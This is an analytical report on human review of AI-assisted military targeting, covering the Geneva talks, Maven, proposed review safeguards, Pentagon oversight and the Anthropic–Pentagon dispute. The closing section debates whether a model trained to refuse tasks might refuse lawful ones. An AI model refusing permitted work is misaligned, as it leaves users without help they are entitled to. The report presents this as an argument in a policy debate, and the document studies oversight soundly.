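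The two policies are compatible as written. As with Maven, the web could leave lawyers more or less time for each target, depending on how commanders use the hours it saves. The test in Estonia can't settle this, because soldiers on an exercise don't have to work out whether a real clinic has moved into a missile store. Britain's rules are fairly complete, but with the web not due until 2027, there is almost no public record of how they work in combat.

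Britain has also resisted turning its phrase into treaty law. In November, Britain, France, Germany, Turkey, Japan and South Korea were among the countries that opposed a new binding law on autonomous weapons and preferred a voluntary agreement, according to Antena 3's summary of the Guardian's reporting. Some delegates argued that existing humanitarian law was enough.

### The talks in Geneva

Those countries were meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. An expert group chaired by Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons.

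The GGE on LAWS's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and spelled this out more fully than Britain's policy does. It called on states to limit the types of targets a weapon can attack on its own, and the area, duration and number of those attacks. It also called on them to make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, and to use it only against military objects, which would rule out targeting people. The draft used "should" for most of these measures, which is weaker than "must" in such a text.

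The United States and Russia then weakened the draft in September, The Washington Post reported, citing documents and three people familiar with closed talks. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* relays that their diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the last day. They removed requirements that weapons be "predictable" and "reliable" and that humans review AI-identified military targets before an attack. Human Rights Watch noted that the final report also dropped references to tracing and explaining how a system reached its decision. The report kept the statement that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment.

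The deleted review clause may have been stronger than it sounds. The draft is about weapons that can choose and attack targets without an operator's intervention. If the clause required a person to review every target before an attack, states could hardly use the weapons that way, and governments that want to keep them would have had reason to treat the clause as a ban. But the clause might have meant reviewing types of targets in advance, and the public accounts don't give its exact wording. The December draft had only a looser version, under which a human would assess the legal obligations.

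The expert group adopted the remaining text by consensus on 4 September. A few days later, Austria complained of important deletions and of "partly fundamental changes" that a few delegations had proposed at the last minute, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria still called the text a solid basis for negotiations.

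#### Does the text cover software that only proposes targets?

The December draft does not cover Lavender, the Gospel or the Maven Smart System. It defines an autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. These three systems do not engage targets themselves; a person acts on what they propose. The draft's call for states to reduce automation bias also applies only to autonomous weapons, even though the person most exposed to that bias is the officer who approves a list of buildings proposed by such software.

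Two remarks by the chair make the boundary a little less clear. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said on the group's last day that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He also distinguished, much as Directive 3000.09 does, between a particular formation that people have chosen and a category of objects from which the system picks.

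On this reading, a Ukrainian drone that can only follow the truck its pilot has locked onto would probably fall outside the definition. If an update let the drone search for trucks by itself, it would probably fall inside, even if a pilot still chose the target. One could argue that a targeting network also falls inside if it can go from detection to firing without anyone's approval. But that argument would fail for a network that physically can't launch anything until an officer responds, however little the officer knows.

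#### The November result

Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in October, 163 states backed a call to negotiate an instrument in a committee of the UN General Assembly. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked the review conference in November to start work on a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon and names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents.

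Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the changes to the text on the final night. A mandate to negotiate a binding protocol was reduced to one for an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about 2 a.m. the text still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to both. By 3:30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got what they had sought. That judgment is partisan, since he works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but the final wording he reports matches other accounts.

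Experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a treaty was still open. The experts' task goes beyond another round of discussion, but any party can still block the result.

The main powers did not all take the same position.

- The United States argued that existing law suffices and declined to commit to a treaty. Diplomats told the Guardian that its delegation looked for a statement everyone could accept, unlike Russia's, which they accused of stalling in bad faith. The US delegation also said that Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, had discussed the need for human control that week.
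- Russia said in September that human control is important but that each state should choose its own methods. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions.
- China supported further rules as long as states agreed on them by consensus. The Guardian listed it among the countries that backed a new protocol or were open to one, along with Ukraine and Iran.

A state can accept shared wording on human control without committing to much. Before the September text was adopted, Turkey's delegate said for the record that references to human judgment and control create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control at every phase. Turkey was ready to accept the text on that understanding, while Austria accepted it as a step toward a treaty.

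### Which rules changed what anyone did?

Rules that set a standard for the quality of review have the weakest record. Israel's directives call for independent examination, Britain's policy for appropriate involvement, and the Geneva text for judgment and control, but none specifies how much is enough. If the officers' testimony about Gaza is right, one such directive stayed in force while the check it required shrank to 20 seconds. Britain's policy may work better because it requires named people to keep evidence, but it hasn't been tested in war.

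Numerical limits seem to constrain officers more, because an officer and her superior can both tell whether a strike is expected to kill 15 civilians or 25. But according to the Times, the Israeli ceiling of 20 also allowed officers to accept harm that they previously had to justify to someone more senior. A daily limit on targets per reviewer would be just as easy to follow, but none of these militaries has published one.

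In at least one case, a supplier has enforced its terms against a military customer. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after reports that the army was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The company's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and it could enforce them without a court or a treaty. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the data elsewhere, so the practice probably continued without Microsoft. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clauses are meant to deny suppliers even that much influence.

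Treaties that ban a particular object are easier to check than rules about judgment, because an inspector can recognize a mine or a cluster bomb. The Geneva convention has produced no new weapons law for about 30 years, as Antena 3 notes, and states that wanted to ban cluster munitions did so outside it in 2008. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same without Russia or the United States, but the treaty would not bind those two countries, which have some of the most advanced programs, and its members could later withdraw. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to withdraw from the ban on antipersonnel mines, and Ukraine said it was suspending its obligations. All six cited the threat from Russia, which had never joined.

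## Can faster targeting be combined with careful review?

A command does not need a treaty or a new Pentagon directive to limit how quickly its officers approve targets. Software that speeds up the rest of targeting should make such limits easier to accept, as long as commanders use some of the saved time for review.

### What software could give back

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told CBS News in October that one person could now do in four hours what used to take 50 people two weeks, according to Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High*. With 40-hour weeks, that is a drop from 4,000 staff hours to four. Sankar has a financial interest in the claim and probably chose a favorable example. But even if the real figure were 40 hours, a command could add 400 hours of review and still use about a ninth of the old labor.

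Software can also make comparisons that no staff could finish in time. Suppose analysts want to check 1,000 buildings against ten public sources each, such as online maps, school lists and business directories. At three minutes per source, that takes 500 hours. A program could do it far faster and pass on only the mismatches. The targeting experts who spoke to Bloomberg News suggest something similar, with automatic checks against Google Maps. The school at Minab had a website that such a program could have found.

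The best argument for speed is that it can allow a review closer to the strike. People working by hand may check a building two weeks before a strike and have no time to check it again. Software could repeat its comparisons for every building on the list an hour before launch, and a person could then look at whatever had changed. If patients moved into the building on the naval base last Tuesday, reviewers are more likely to find out with a fast process than with a slow one.

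A clinic inside a naval base may not appear on any public map, and an enemy could add a false listing to protect a missile store. A person therefore has to check before an unlisted building is cleared for attack or a listed one loses its protection.

Software that detects more can also lead to more mistaken attacks. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 US raid in Barisha, Syria, in which Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. Shabibi describes them as farm laborers going home from an olive press, but the US military rejected the survivor's claim of harm. If Shabibi is right, the software detected the vehicle correctly, but nobody established who was in it.

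### Palantir's new checks

After the Minab strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that "re-review underlying intelligence to identify factors that would disqualify a target", a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg in a story the Los Angeles Times carried. The tools also flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The person said the tools had already caught some anomalies.

This evidence is encouraging but very thin. An "anomaly" could be as serious as a school listed as a barracks or as minor as a misspelled street name. The person did not say how many targets the tools had examined, how many warnings were false, or how many errors they had missed.

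Sankar disputes Bloomberg's account of the strike and thinks human error was the likely cause. He said Palantir responded with AI that "double checks more of the work outside the process that we own", Asianet Newsable reports. That is a sensible response, but it could confuse users about who is responsible for Maven's data. Palantir disclaims responsibility, but because its tools now examine the data, an officer could easily believe the company vouches for it.

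Palantir also has political reasons to advertise the tools. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) links the company's new focus on civilian protection to the challenge it faces in a divided Washington. The tools may still work well, but someone other than Palantir should test them. Testers could run them on several hundred old target files for which investigators have since established the facts, and count the errors caught, the errors missed and the false alarms. Testing the tools on the Minab file alone would prove little, because the developers already knew what was wrong with it.

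Such a test should produce what the Pentagon calls an "assurance case," which Courtney describes as a structured argument, backed by test results, that a system is trustworthy enough for a specific range of uses. He adds that each service now decides for itself how much evidence is enough. The range of uses matters a lot here because a checking tool that finds schools in Iran might miss them in a country with fewer public records.

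### Seven ways to protect a review

An automatic warning is useful only if someone has the time and authority to act on it. The arrangements below are proposals, though some resemble existing practice.

| Arrangement | What it protects | Nearest known practice |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on approvals per reviewer per hour | Time | None in the public US rules |
| Review time set by risk | Time | US doctrine separates planned from urgent targets, but sets no minimum times |
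| Expiry date on target data | Time, by keeping the review recent | US systems reportedly flagged old records, but commanders could proceed anyway |
| Reviewer with separate sources | Independent evidence | US intelligence agencies vet some targets |
| Mandatory civilian harm check | Independent evidence and authority to refuse | US commands had made this check routine but not mandatory |
| Log of rejections | Authority to refuse and responsibility | Unclear |
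| Seeded false targets | All four conditions, indirectly, by measuring results | Unclear for targeting; airports test baggage screeners this way |

A ceiling limits how many approvals the software accepts from each reviewer per hour. If 20 reviewers may each approve one building an hour and they work ten hours a day, the command can approve 200 buildings a day, and 1,000 buildings take five days. The commander knows about this delay in advance and can add reviewers or shorten the list. Refusals shouldn't count toward the limit, or an officer who quickly spots a clinic would use up a slot by refusing it. A ceiling doesn't guarantee careful review, because a reviewer can approve a building at a glance and then wait out the rest of the hour.

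A single limit on targeting speed would endanger a crew under missile attack. A command could instead rely on limits set in advance for incoming missiles, and require two minutes of review for a tank in open desert and an hour or more for a building in a town. Setting review time by risk adds almost no delay in missile defense and the most in planned strikes, where delay usually does the least harm. But staff in a hurry could label a building urgent, so the category should depend on physical facts, such as whether the target can move or is attacking someone, not on the commander's chosen date.

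An expiry date on a target record blocks approval of a strike once the evidence is too old. Each record needs two dates, one for the building's location and one for its use. Targeting staff for the Minab strike reportedly relied on images about seven years old (Free Press Journal, *Minab School Strike*), so even a five-year limit would have stopped the strike until someone checked the site again. If 600 of 1,000 records have expired and each takes 15 minutes to renew, renewing them all takes 150 hours. Staff should have to attach new evidence to renew a record, since otherwise they could just change the date.

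A second reviewer with separate sources tries to identify the building without seeing the software's label or the first reviewer's conclusion. She might start from new satellite images, local websites or intercepted calls that never went into the main database. Because this adds work, a command would probably reserve it for buildings and other targets that are easy to misidentify. A command that cuts as many staff as the software allows may have nobody left to do the second review.

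Ten specialists, the size of Centcom's team before the cuts, would need five days to check 1,000 targets for civilian harm at 30 minutes per target. If the check is mandatory, planners can't skip it when they are busy. Protecting the specialist's authority to refuse also requires letting her put a target on hold until a senior commander personally overrules her.

Logging the rejection of a target takes perhaps a minute. The entry should record who rejected it, why, and which evidence that person had opened. A commander could then credit officers for the clinics they removed from the target list, though a bad commander could use the same log to identify who was slowing down targeting. Requiring a written reason for approvals too would at least make approving a target no easier than rejecting it.

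Seeded false targets are files that testers know to be wrong, such as a school labeled as a military site, and mix in with real ones. Airport security services use a similar method, in which software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether screeners notice them. If one file in 20 is a seed, the seeds take up about 5 percent of review time. Seeding also gives reviewers a reason to stay alert, because wrong files are no longer rare.

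A command would need many seeded errors to estimate precisely how often reviewers catch them. If reviewers catch 12 out of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 80 percent. If they catch 120 out of 200, the range narrows to roughly 53 to 67 percent.

Seeds also pose a danger that they don't pose at an airport. The defense publisher Janes, citing conversations with Palantir staff, reports that parts of the company's platform can be automated to the point where a person's approval of a target completes the firing circuit from sensor to weapon. In such a system, approving a seeded school with real coordinates could cause a real strike. The software would have to block every seed from the firing network, and testers would have to confirm that the block works before each use.

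### Will commanders spend the saving on more strikes?

Sankar said in March that AI had let US forces accomplish more than twice as much per day of strikes with significantly fewer analysts, according to International Business Times' *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War*. He meant this as praise, but it describes a command that used the efficiency gains to carry out more strikes and reduce its staff.

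Figures from Somalia, where US special forces began using an early version of Maven in December 2017, also offer little evidence that faster targeting can be combined with careful review. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026) reports that Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, documented 64 strikes attributed to US forces in the two years before Maven arrived and 153 in the two years after. Documented civilian deaths rose from at least 25 to at least 79. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the larger number of strikes accounts for roughly two-thirds of the increase in deaths.

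These figures don't prove that Maven caused the extra deaths. Banner and Backbone also lists looser targeting rules, approval by more junior officers, the designation of part of Somalia as an area of active hostilities and wider use of contractors. Shabibi notes that the number of US strikes aided by Maven's algorithms is still classified. But the figures also don't support the claim that AI has already made strikes safer for civilians.

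Defenders of faster targeting can fairly reply that more strikes may shorten a war and that the software doesn't decide how many targets to attack. For the same reasons, the hours saved will go to review only if someone reserves them before the pressure to attack more targets starts. A ceiling on the number of targets does this better than a general promise to be careful, because a commander has to change a number to exceed it.

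### Trusting the check too much

Klare reports that Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, has raised the problem of people failing to double-check a program's recommendations. An automatic check could make this worse if officers stop examining buildings that pass it.

When reviewers trust a check and become careless, the harm depends on how good the check is. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and reviewers working without the check catch ten. If the command adds a check that flags 16 of the 20, and a person confirms each flag, only four wrong targets get through even if reviewers become completely careless about the rest. If the check flags only six, careless reviewers let 14 through. A check can therefore reduce errors even when reviewers trust it too much, as long as it catches more than they did on their own. The worst case is trusting a check that doesn't exist,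 as some staff at Minab seem to have done.

False alarms add to reviewers' work. If the good check also flags a tenth of the 980 correct targets, reviewers get 114 warnings, of which only 16, about one in seven, identify wrong targets. At half an hour each, the warnings take 57 hours to review. That seems well worth the time, but after a long run of false alarms a tired officer may start to dismiss real warnings.

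The display can help by listing what the program couldn't check, such as "newest image 14 months old, no public listing, school records unavailable", instead of showing a green tick that encourages an officer to move on. Planted test cases that the program fails to flag would then show whether officers still look for themselves.

### When the enemy won't wait

The hardest objection to answer is that the delay from careful review may kill the commander's own sailors. A command that waits a day to check a missile store may lose a ship to the missiles stored there. This objection applies mainly to the first days of a major war.

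Analysts can do much of the checking in peacetime. If a command keeps files on 10,000 buildings and an analyst spends 15 minutes on each file four times a year, the reviews take 10,000 hours a year, the work of about six full-time analysts. Saving those six salaries would not justify entering a war with most of the records ten years out of date.

When the war starts, the commander can leave any buildings with outdated files for a later wave. If one of them can't wait, she could override its expiry date, sign her name and give the reason. She shouldn't be able to override 600 records at once, since she can't have a separate reason for each.

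### Limits inside the software

Elise Annett, a research fellow at the National Defense University, argues that ethical and legal limits work better when they are built into models, interfaces and command workflows than when they are applied through occasional outside review. This is her own view, not the university's, and she offers no test of it. It is plausible for targeting, because software can block approval of a strike if the reviewer hasn't opened the latest image, whereas an outside auditor may arrive months after the strike.

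The drawback of building review limits into the software is that whoever controls the settings can change them. Palantir's UK defense lead told Janes that a human remains in the loop but that the system can adapt to what a military requires. One command could therefore set a minimum review time of one hour and another one minute, and the screen might look much the same. Every change to these limits should be recorded and require approval from someone outside the targeting cell.

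Annett also wants people to move between being in the loop and on the loop as the tempo of operations and the risk of escalation change. She adds a third role, "near the loop", in which people influence the machine by setting its thresholds and aims. Shifting control with the tempo makes sense for missile defense, where the enemy sets the tempo. But in a planned campaign the commander sets much of it, so if control relaxed whenever the tempo rose, the commander could justify a weaker review by rushing. Tying the level of control to the type of target would be safer.

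### A planned strike on one building, redesigned

In this example, a command has 1,000 staff hours to review a target list that includes the naval base building discussed earlier, which is listed as a missile store but is now a clinic. Software prepares each file in six minutes. Each building then gets an hour of review, another half hour of checks against separate sources and another half hour on civilian harm, for a total of 2.1 hours. At that rate, 400 real buildings and 20 seeds take 882 hours, leaving 118 for disputes and final checks. The old process in the earlier model handled 200 buildings with an hour of review each, so the new one handles twice as many and spends twice as long reviewing each. Thirty people working ten-hour days could finish in under four days.

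1. **The commander sets the limit.** She caps the list at 400 buildings before anyone starts to fill it. Because this target is a fixed building, it gets the full review, whatever date she has in mind for the attack.

2. **Software builds the file.** It traces each fact to the place where someone first recorded it, and finds that three reports of missiles all come from one image, now three years old. The evidence about the building's use has expired, so the software blocks approval and requests a new image. A search of public maps finds nothing, and the file records that result without treating it as clearance.

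3. **The first reviewer decides before seeing the label.** She studies the images for an hour and writes down what she thinks the building is. Only then does the software show her its own answer. She sees a guarded building with regular deliveries and concludes that it could well be a missile store.

4. **The second reviewer uses other sources.** He doesn't know what she concluded. He finds last month's photograph of patients at the door and writes that the building is probably a clinic.

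5. **A civilian harm specialist puts the target on hold.** She estimates how many people are inside at different hours and asks whether any missiles remain. The hold costs the command one target out of 400 for now, and the log credits both her and the second reviewer.

6. **The commander sees the disagreement.** Her brief puts the old image and the new photograph side by side, with a lawyer's advice on both. She can refuse the target, ask for more evidence or overrule the hold in writing. Here she refuses, and staff correct the main database the same day so that the building doesn't return on next week's list.

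7. **Staff recheck the approved buildings before launch.** The software repeats its searches an hour before the strike, and a person looks at any building where something has changed. If the question can't be settled in time, that building moves to a later wave.

8. **A serious error stops similar strikes.** In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson criticizes the lack of any rule requiring a pause and an independent audit after grave civilian harm. Halting a whole campaign could endanger the command's own forces, so this process uses a narrower rule. If analysts find after a strike that an approved building was a school, the software immediately holds every remaining target whose evidence comes from the same source or has the same gap, and staff review those files again before anyone fires.

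## Who can find out whether practice matches the rules?

A command could adopt every safeguard in that redesigned process on paper and still let its officers approve a building as a target in ten seconds. People outside the command would find out only if someone could inspect its records, test its software or question its officers. Auditors, testers, members of Congress and software suppliers all have some power to do this, but none of them has published how long US officers spend reviewing a target.

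### What auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress. It has a legal right to most of a department's records and can sue if the department withholds them, but it can only recommend changes. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how the Pentagon applies its six tenets of "responsible AI", which the Deputy Secretary of Defense set out in a memo in May 2021.

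- **Governance:** each part of the department has people and procedures to oversee its AI.
- **Warfighter trust:** troops get training, and testing includes real-time monitoring and feedback from users.
- **Product and acquisition lifecycle:** staff manage risks from a system's design through its use.
- **Requirements validation:** the official list of what a system must do includes responsible AI.
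- **Ecosystem:** the department works with universities, companies and allies on shared norms.
- **Workforce:** the department hires and trains people who understand all this.

For a program that ranks buildings, requirements validation could mean writing into the contract a certain accuracy in recognizing clinics, as well as speed in finding missile stores. But none of the tenets sets a minimum review time or requires a person to approve a strike. The memo is less binding than a directive, but Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told NPR in a story carried by KJZZ that the department "has signaled" that the tenets "should be implemented". A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks, and 29 were still incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

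GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, the Navy and Special Operations Command, about one AI project each. Four officials said none of their project's requirements were aligned with the tenets. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after fielding, and the other seven expected someone would. If a command moves a program to a new country and it starts to confuse clinics with barracks, monitoring is how the command would notice before a strike.

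Six officials had identified risks in using their projects in operations. This may be one of the better results, since a team that looks for risks should find some. The four who had identified none may have had simple or unfinished projects, or may not have looked very hard.

The survey is too small to show how common any of this is. The Pentagon's AI office counted 378 AI projects in February 2026 and thought the real number was probably higher, so GAO asked about fewer than 3 percent of them. GAO didn't pick the projects at random, and even if it had, four out of ten would be consistent with a department-wide share anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. Officials were also describing their own projects, so their admissions are more believable than their reassurances.

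EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that GAO's survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, about five months before Hegseth's AI strategy. The answers therefore can't show how that strategy affected oversight, but they could serve as a baseline if GAO asks the same questions again.

Two written answers bear more directly on targeting. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps lacked responsible AI tools in its classified environment, where much targeting work takes place. The Air Force complained that the data and algorithms behind companies' proprietary models weren't transparent. If the Air Force can't find out what data a model learned from, an officer can hardly find out whether that data included old images of a naval base.

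### Three people and a council without a charter

The Pentagon had authorized ten posts, including an AI ethicist, for the division that helps the rest of the department apply the tenets. In February 2026 only three were filled, or one person for every 126 of the 378 projects. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while their office was being reorganized.

The council in which the services share advice on responsible AI also stopped meeting from late 2024 until August 2025. Four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems they could have handled better together. The gap began before Hegseth took office, and staff said it happened because of other work, such as writing guidance on generative AI. So a speed-first policy can't fully explain weak oversight.

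In August 2025 the Pentagon also made the AI office report to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, instead of the Deputy Secretary. Hegseth later had Michael set up the board that can waive rules to speed up AI. The people who promote the tenets therefore work for the official in charge of removing barriers. Michael could use that position to get testers the data they need, but he could also treat the tenets as a barrier to remove.

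GAO recommended that the Pentagon write a charter for the council and address the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October, a GAO representative told NPR. GAO can keep listing the recommendations as open, and it has asked Congress to order the department to carry out several older ones. Such pressure sometimes works. After an earlier audit, the Pentagon put the principles of GAO's accountability framework into its 2023 AI strategy, and GAO accepted that as meeting its recommendation. Hiring seven people is harder than adding principles to a strategy, though, and carrying out both new recommendations still would not show anyone how officers review targets.

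The Pentagon's inspector general works inside the department and can demand documents from across it. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's...* reviews how the AI office governs and buys AI, and lists two recommendations, one already carried out and the other agreed to. But the law lets the Secretary stop an audit that needs sensitive operational plans or intelligence, as long as he tells Congress why, and an audit of how a command chose its targets would need both.

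### Half as many testers

Auditors mostly have to ask how often officers using the software approve a wrong target, but testers could measure it. They could give a team realistic files, some with wrong targets, and count how many of those the team approves.

Congress created the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing in 1983 because it doubted that the services would judge their own weapons strictly enough. The services run most of the tests, while the office approves the plans for major programs, evaluates the results and reports to both the Secretary and Congress. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 staff to 46. He argued that it duplicated work done elsewhere, and he expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year.

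The office existed to give a second opinion because the service that runs a test usually also wants the weapon, though there may well have been some duplication. With half the staff, each remaining person has to cover about twice as many programs or examine each one less closely.

The staffing cut probably affects AI programs more than most others. A missile's design can stay much the same for years, so one thorough evaluation remains useful. If a command takes a new AI model every month, as Hegseth's strategy would allow, it may need twelve evaluations a year to know which buildings the current version gets wrong. The office published the department's manual on testing AI and autonomous systems only in December 2024, so the people who knew the new rules best had little time to apply them before the cut. The Pentagon hasn't published how many AI tests, if any, it dropped or shortened afterward,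 so the effect on AI programs is an inference from the staffing numbers.

Testing doesn't have to cause delay. In a separate review, GAO compared the Pentagon's testing policies with those of companies that bring complex products to market quickly, and recommended involving testers earlier, testing repeatedly and collecting user feedback throughout. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*, the Pentagon accepted seven of the 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. The Navy rejected a rule that would have formalized user feedback in its test plans, saying existing policy already directs programs to work with fleet operators. That policy may be enough for ships, but with targeting software, a written record of users' complaints would be one of the few ways for an outsider to learn that officers had noticed a fault.

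The test office's main legal power is poorly suited to software. A major weapon program generally can't go into full production until the office has reported on its operational tests. This can delay a missile, but a command can copy software to another headquarters without producing anything. The office's public annual reports may therefore do more than its formal powers to slow a bad targeting program, if its staff still have time to examine it.

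### What Congress is entitled to know

Two defense acts give Congress information about autonomous weapons that the public doesn't have. The act for fiscal 2024 requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defense committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. The act for fiscal 2025 requires annual reports to the same committees through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

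Under the first duty, the committees should have heard by 3 October if Hegseth had quietly issued a new directive by the 3 September deadline. Members could then have said publicly that the policy had changed, even if they couldn't discuss its classified parts. No member appears to have done so, which is a modest reason to think the new directive is late rather than secret.

Neither duty covers the programs that rank buildings for officers to approve, because those programs aren't autonomous weapons. Neither covers the targeting doctrine of April 2026, because it isn't part of the directive. The Pentagon could fully meet both duties without telling Congress anything about the software that Centcom used against Iran.

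Lawmakers have to ask about that software themselves. A hearing like the 16 September one that Oliverio covered can put doubts about human approval on the record and make officials answer them. But a witness from outside the Pentagon can't say how long anyone looked at the school in Minab, and an official who knows may answer that the investigation is still open.

Five days later Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote that recent events had given them "growing concern" about agencies putting adoption and experimentation ahead of effective governance, according to Military Times. All three are Democrats, and in 2026 their party lacked the majority it needed to issue subpoenas. Republican congressman Don Bacon had raised a similar concern at a hearing in May 2025, when he said the Pentagon is often unclear about who is responsible for what. The same problem arose after Minab,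 where everyone involved could say that someone else was responsible.

Congress can compel answers when a majority wants them. In the defense act of December 2025, it withheld a quarter of the travel budget for Hegseth's office until the Pentagon handed over unedited video of its strikes on suspected drug boats. It could withhold money in the same way to get the Minab findings, since asking for them has not been enough.

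The Senate committee's clause for the fiscal 2027 defense act would require human judgment in planning attacks with AI. If Congress enacts it, members could ask whether commands met that standard. But unless commands also have to record their reviews, a general could reply that the judgment was appropriate, and nobody could check. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a less prominent Senate proposal on incident reports from the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. That could be more useful for finding faults, as long as the definition of an incident includes a wrong target that someone caught in time.

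### Anthropic's two limits

Suppliers can attach conditions to their products, and Anthropic has tried to hold the Pentagon to them. The company had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first developer of leading AI models to put them on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The department began using Anthropic's Claude model in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. That September, the department insisted on "all lawful uses", four months before Hegseth's strategy made the demand general. Anthropic says in its court filing that it gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

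Talks failed, and on 27 February 2026 President Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. The war with Iran began the next day, with Centcom using Claude through Maven. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The department's chief information officer ordered the company's products removed from Pentagon systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

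The courts have split over the two designations. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down the one made under a statute about sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". She held that this description didn't fit a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith, and that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by trying to make a public example of it.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute behind that designation covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to do certain tasks, and that the company's motives don't matter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions",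 as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The company asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling could extend a law about hostile foreign actors to every government contractor. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the administration opposed this on 18 November because it saw no broad legal question to settle. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are little evidence for a forecast. News searches to early December found no decision, so the exclusion stands for now.

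### Should a company hold a veto?

Emil Michael made the government's case on CNBC on 20 November. He complained that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, and asked who is in the Pentagon's supply chain "besides weapons developers", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His list is much longer than the two limits in Anthropic's filing. He may have been describing the company's earlier terms, or how the Pentagon thinks the model behaves in practice. Unlike a ban on fully autonomous weapons, a ban on battlefield management would cover much of what Maven does.

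The argument against a veto doesn't depend on the longer list. Voters can remove a president who misuses weapons, but not the head of a software company. If one supplier may forbid autonomous weapons, another might forbid operations in defense of a particular ally, and people who approve of the first limit would have trouble explaining why the second is unacceptable. A limit inside the model is also riskier than one in a contract, which officers can read and plan around. A model trained to refuse certain tasks may also refuse a lawful one that resembles them, and officers might not discover this until their base is under drone attack.

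The first reason to give the supplier a veto is that Anthropic has tested Claude more than any command has. Language models still invent facts. If the company thinks the model isn't reliable enough to choose targets alone, its refusal is a bit like a manufacturer declining to certify a product beyond its tested limits. Neither the law of war nor Directive 3000.09 would necessarily prevent the military from using Claude this way, and the Secretary can rewrite the directive. For a while, then, a contract term could be the only fixed requirement that a person choose the target.

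The parachute comparison works for reliability but not for morality. If Claude became better than officers at telling clinics from barracks, a company that still refused would be making a moral judgment about war. Private citizens are free to make such judgments about their own work, and companies often turn down customers, but they have a weaker claim to decide what a customer may do with other companies' products.

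A reasonable rule would let a supplier refuse a use if it states the limit before the sale, and let the Pentagon then buy from someone else. By May the Pentagon had cleared eight AI suppliers for its most secret networks, so it didn't depend on Anthropic alone. The designation went further than ending a contract, since it also restricted what other contractors could use. The government can fairly reply that a limit in a contractor's tools may end up in the weapon the contractor builds. That justifies keeping Claude out of such weapons, but it is a weaker reason to keep it out of all of contractors' other work for the department.

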